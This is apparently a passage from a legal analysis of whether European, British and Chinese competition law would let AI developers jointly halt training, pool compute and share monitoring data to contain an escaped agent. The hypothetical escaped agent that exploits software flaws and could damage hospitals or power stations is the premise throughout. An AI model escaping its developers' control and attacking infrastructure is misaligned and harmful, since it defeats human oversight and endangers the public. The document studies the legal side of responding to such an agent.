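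A better precedent for the companies is the Commission's CECED decision, published in 2000. Nearly all the makers and importers of washing machines in Europe had agreed to stop making and importing the models that wasted the most electricity. The Commission approved the agreement, partly because it estimated the environmental benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost of buying an efficient machine. An American court following the 1978 engineers' case would probably not have considered that benefit.

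AI companies would find the arithmetic much harder. If a two-month halt cost users €500 million in delayed improvements and cut the chance of a €20 billion disaster from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, its expected benefit would be €800 million, and the companies would have a good case. But nobody can measure those probabilities reliably, and the companies bear the burden of proof. The Commission's current guidelines also count benefits to society only where the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers who pay. Many victims of a rogue system might not be customers of any developer in the agreement.

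The companies might also argue that Article 101 doesn't apply to them at all. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court accepted that a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants could escape the prohibition because it served the proper practice of law. But in its 2023 judgment on football's European Super League, the Court ruled out this argument for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

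### What the 2023 guidelines allow

The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, are the nearest European equivalent of the guidelines that the American agencies withdrew in 2024.

For research, a European Commission regulation automatically exempts joint projects between competitors with no more than 25 per cent of the market between them. Three leading developers would probably exceed that limit and have to argue their case under the four conditions for exemption. The regulation is still a useful guide to the Commission's thinking. Under it, a promise to stay out of independent research in the same field counts as a serious restriction only if it continues after the joint project ends. A halt to one training method during a joint investigation is close to a promise that lasts only as long as the project. However, under the regulation as Felstead quotes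 it, consumers are expected to benefit from better products, lower prices or "a quicker launch", and a halt to releases has the opposite effect.

Under the guidelines, a standard is unlikely to be a problem if anyone can help set it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. A separate safe harbour covers sustainability standards, which can bind the companies that sign up as long as each remains free to do better. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) calls this the only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards, but the general conditions above are also one. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include resilient infrastructure, so a binding standard for containing AI agents might qualify, though the argument would be novel.

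**Exchanges of information** are riskier. Under the guidelines, swapping plans for future products, or current and future capacity, can be unlawful by its object. This complicates step 3, because companies can't pool compute without saying how much they can spare. Each company could tell an independent coordinator, who would ask for chips without revealing one company's figures to another.

*Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), a law review article, took a similar approach. It checked fourteen forms of AI cooperation against European competition law and suggested safeguards wherever it found a conflict. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts takes a comparable view of the September 2026 proposals. He thinks companies could lawfully discuss common safety standards if the discussions are carefully structured and do not keep new companies out.

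### The carmakers' clean-air agreement

On July 8, 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for an agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the agreement. The companies' cars sprayed AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides, into the exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should run between refills, and exchanged estimates of AdBlue consumption. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required.

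The European Commission's 2021 decision against Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen was its first cartel decision based only on holding back technical development. The carmakers had not fixed prices, and they had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because the case was novel, but AI companies could not expect the same reduction.

The decision would clearly cover an agreement among developers not to monitor their agents more closely than the EU's AI Act requires, and probably also an understanding not to advertise safer agents until every developer has them. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has warned that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to a similar accusation in the United States, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

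The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss the quality of the liquid and develop dosing software together. By analogy, AI developers could agree on a common format for incident reports and build a joint tool for detecting escaped agents. They could also set a minimum level of monitoring if each stayed free to exceed it. Like the American smog case, the decision doesn't settle whether developers may jointly halt a dangerous training method, though the Commission could cite it to show that it will act against limits on technical development.

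### What Europe did in 2020

The Commission's temporary framework of April 8, 2020 is the European model for emergencies. Hospitals were short of medicines and equipment, and manufacturers wanted to coordinate production. The Commission said it would not make an enforcement priority of cooperation that met three conditions:

- It was designed to increase output, and was necessary for that, in order to prevent or relieve a shortage.
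- It was temporary.
- It went no further than strictly necessary.

Companies had to document what they exchanged and show it to the Commission on request. On the same day the Commission sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drugmakers whose members wanted to coordinate supplies for intensive care patients. The letter was an informal assurance that the plan raised no concerns and, like the Justice Department's letters that spring, did not bind courts. The Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022.

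A similar framework would suit pooled compute when the defenders are short of chips. It would not help with a joint halt, because its first condition requires more output. The European Commission would have to write a new test for a halt, and probably could not do so in the first week.

The European Commission abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so Constantin writes that Europe has no waiver to grant, but companies can still ask the Commission for guidance. Since 2022 it has been readier to answer novel questions with guidance letters, and in July 2025 it sent two, one of them about electric equipment for ports. Under Article 10 of the 2003 enforcement regulation, it can also formally declare, on its own initiative, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. It had never used that power by 2025, but such a decision would help companies far more than a letter because national courts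 may not contradict it.

### Britain

Section 2 of Britain's Competition Act 1998 is nearly identical to Article 101, and section 9 contains the same four conditions. Since January 2025, section 2 has also covered agreements carried out abroad that have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the United Kingdom. Executives could in theory go to prison for up to five years for agreeing to limit supply, but not if the companies published the details before carrying out the agreement. AI companies announcing an emergency halt would have good reason to publish those details.

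The CMA's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements currently covers only the environment, but it would be a good template for guidance on AI. Normally, the customers affected by a restriction on competition must get the benefit. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA counts benefits to all British consumers, since everyone suffers from a warmer climate. The same reasoning applies to agreements to stop a rogue system that could damage hospitals or power stations. The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans early, and does not expect to fine those who were open with it and followed its advice.

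In an emergency a minister could do more than the CMA. Under the 1998 Act the Secretary of State can exclude an agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", and can backdate the order. In late March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate on stock, staff and deliveries, with effect from March 1. Such an order binds courts as well as the CMA. The Act doesn't limit it to agreements that increase output, so it could cover a joint halt, which makes it the best emergency tool in Europe, Britain or China.

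British law offers companies little other legal protection for a halt. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in regulation. Companies cannot easily claim that a regulator made them stop if no regulator has the power to do so. The EU has a related gap because its AI Act, as Huijts notes, generally does not cover internal research models.

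A British clearance would not bind Brussels either. Britain and the EU published a cooperation agreement on October 19, 2026, under which they will warn each other of investigations that affect the other's important interests. Each keeps full discretion, according to Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026). In April 2025 the British and EU competition authorities fined carmakers on the same day over the recycling of old vehicles. One complaint was that the companies had agreed not to advertise how far their cars exceeded recycling requirements.

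### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law also applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. Article 17 prohibits competitors from jointly restricting the development of new technology or products and from taking part in joint boycotts, so its plain wording covers steps 4 and 5. American developers face less risk than this wording suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

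Article 20 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law exempts agreements that companies can prove serve certain purposes. These include improving technology, unifying standards and serving the public interest, for example through "disaster relief". For most of these purposes, companies must also show that the agreement will not severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefit. Disaster relief fits the response to an escaped agent better than anything in the EU's Article 101. In April 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces the Chinese law, said that cooperation on medicines, vaccines and protective equipment could qualify for exemption.

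A Chinese developer, D, that wanted to join the defence would have more trouble with other laws:

- **Software flaws.** Under rules in force since 2021, D may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product. It could tell the maker of the program that the agent was exploiting, but not A.
- **Customer data.** D may send abroad the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure, so a list of suspicious accounts would usually be fine. If officials classed the records as "important data", D would need a security assessment that can take 45 working days.
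- **Foreign police.** D needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement agency, so it could not simply answer questions from the FBI.
- **Technology.** China restricts exports of some AI technology, including certain kinds of speech and recommendation software. Officials have 30 working days to consider an application.

Licences are less of an obstacle when a Chinese model is already public. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse July's attack on its machines without help from the model's maker. Getting access to an unreleased Chinese model would be much harder, and American export controls could limit what A sent D in return.

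### What these authorities have said about AI

None of the three authorities appears to have published a statement in 2025 or 2026 on how its competition rules apply to cooperation on AI safety.

In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Britain, Canada and other countries (Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). A company could not rely on this political support in court. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said he was not aware of any talks with Anthropic about the company's proposal to slow development (Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*).

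The EU's competition officials sound less welcoming. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said in March that her staff were examining the whole AI supply chain, including models, data and cloud services, and warned that large companies could entrench their power (Investor.bg, *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*). On September 17 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). An official who holds this view will be hard to convince that safety requires developers to compete less.

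The CMA (2026) addressed AI agents on November 24, when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, but its statement was about consumer protection.

### The order of seeking clearance

Companies could begin the first three steps on the first night, keep a record of what they share and inform the authorities as they go. For a joint halt, each developer could stop on its own while the companies sought clearance for an agreement, in this order:

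1. **The United States.** The companies should settle the American position first, because American plaintiffs can claim triple damages and might use a request to Brussels as evidence of an agreement. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, an emailed notice would be enough.
2. **The European Commission.** The companies should contact it the same day and ask for a guidance letter, or for an Article 10 decision if the halt might last. The Commission can take a case over from the national authorities, so this is better than approaching 27 governments separately.
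3. **Britain.** The companies should approach the CMA and the minister together. A backdated order can repair a delay of a few days, so London can wait if the lawyers are overstretched.
4. **China.** A, B and C need to consult the Chinese authorities only if the halt would affect customers there or if D takes part. D would have to reverse this order and ask its own government before sending A anything sensitive.
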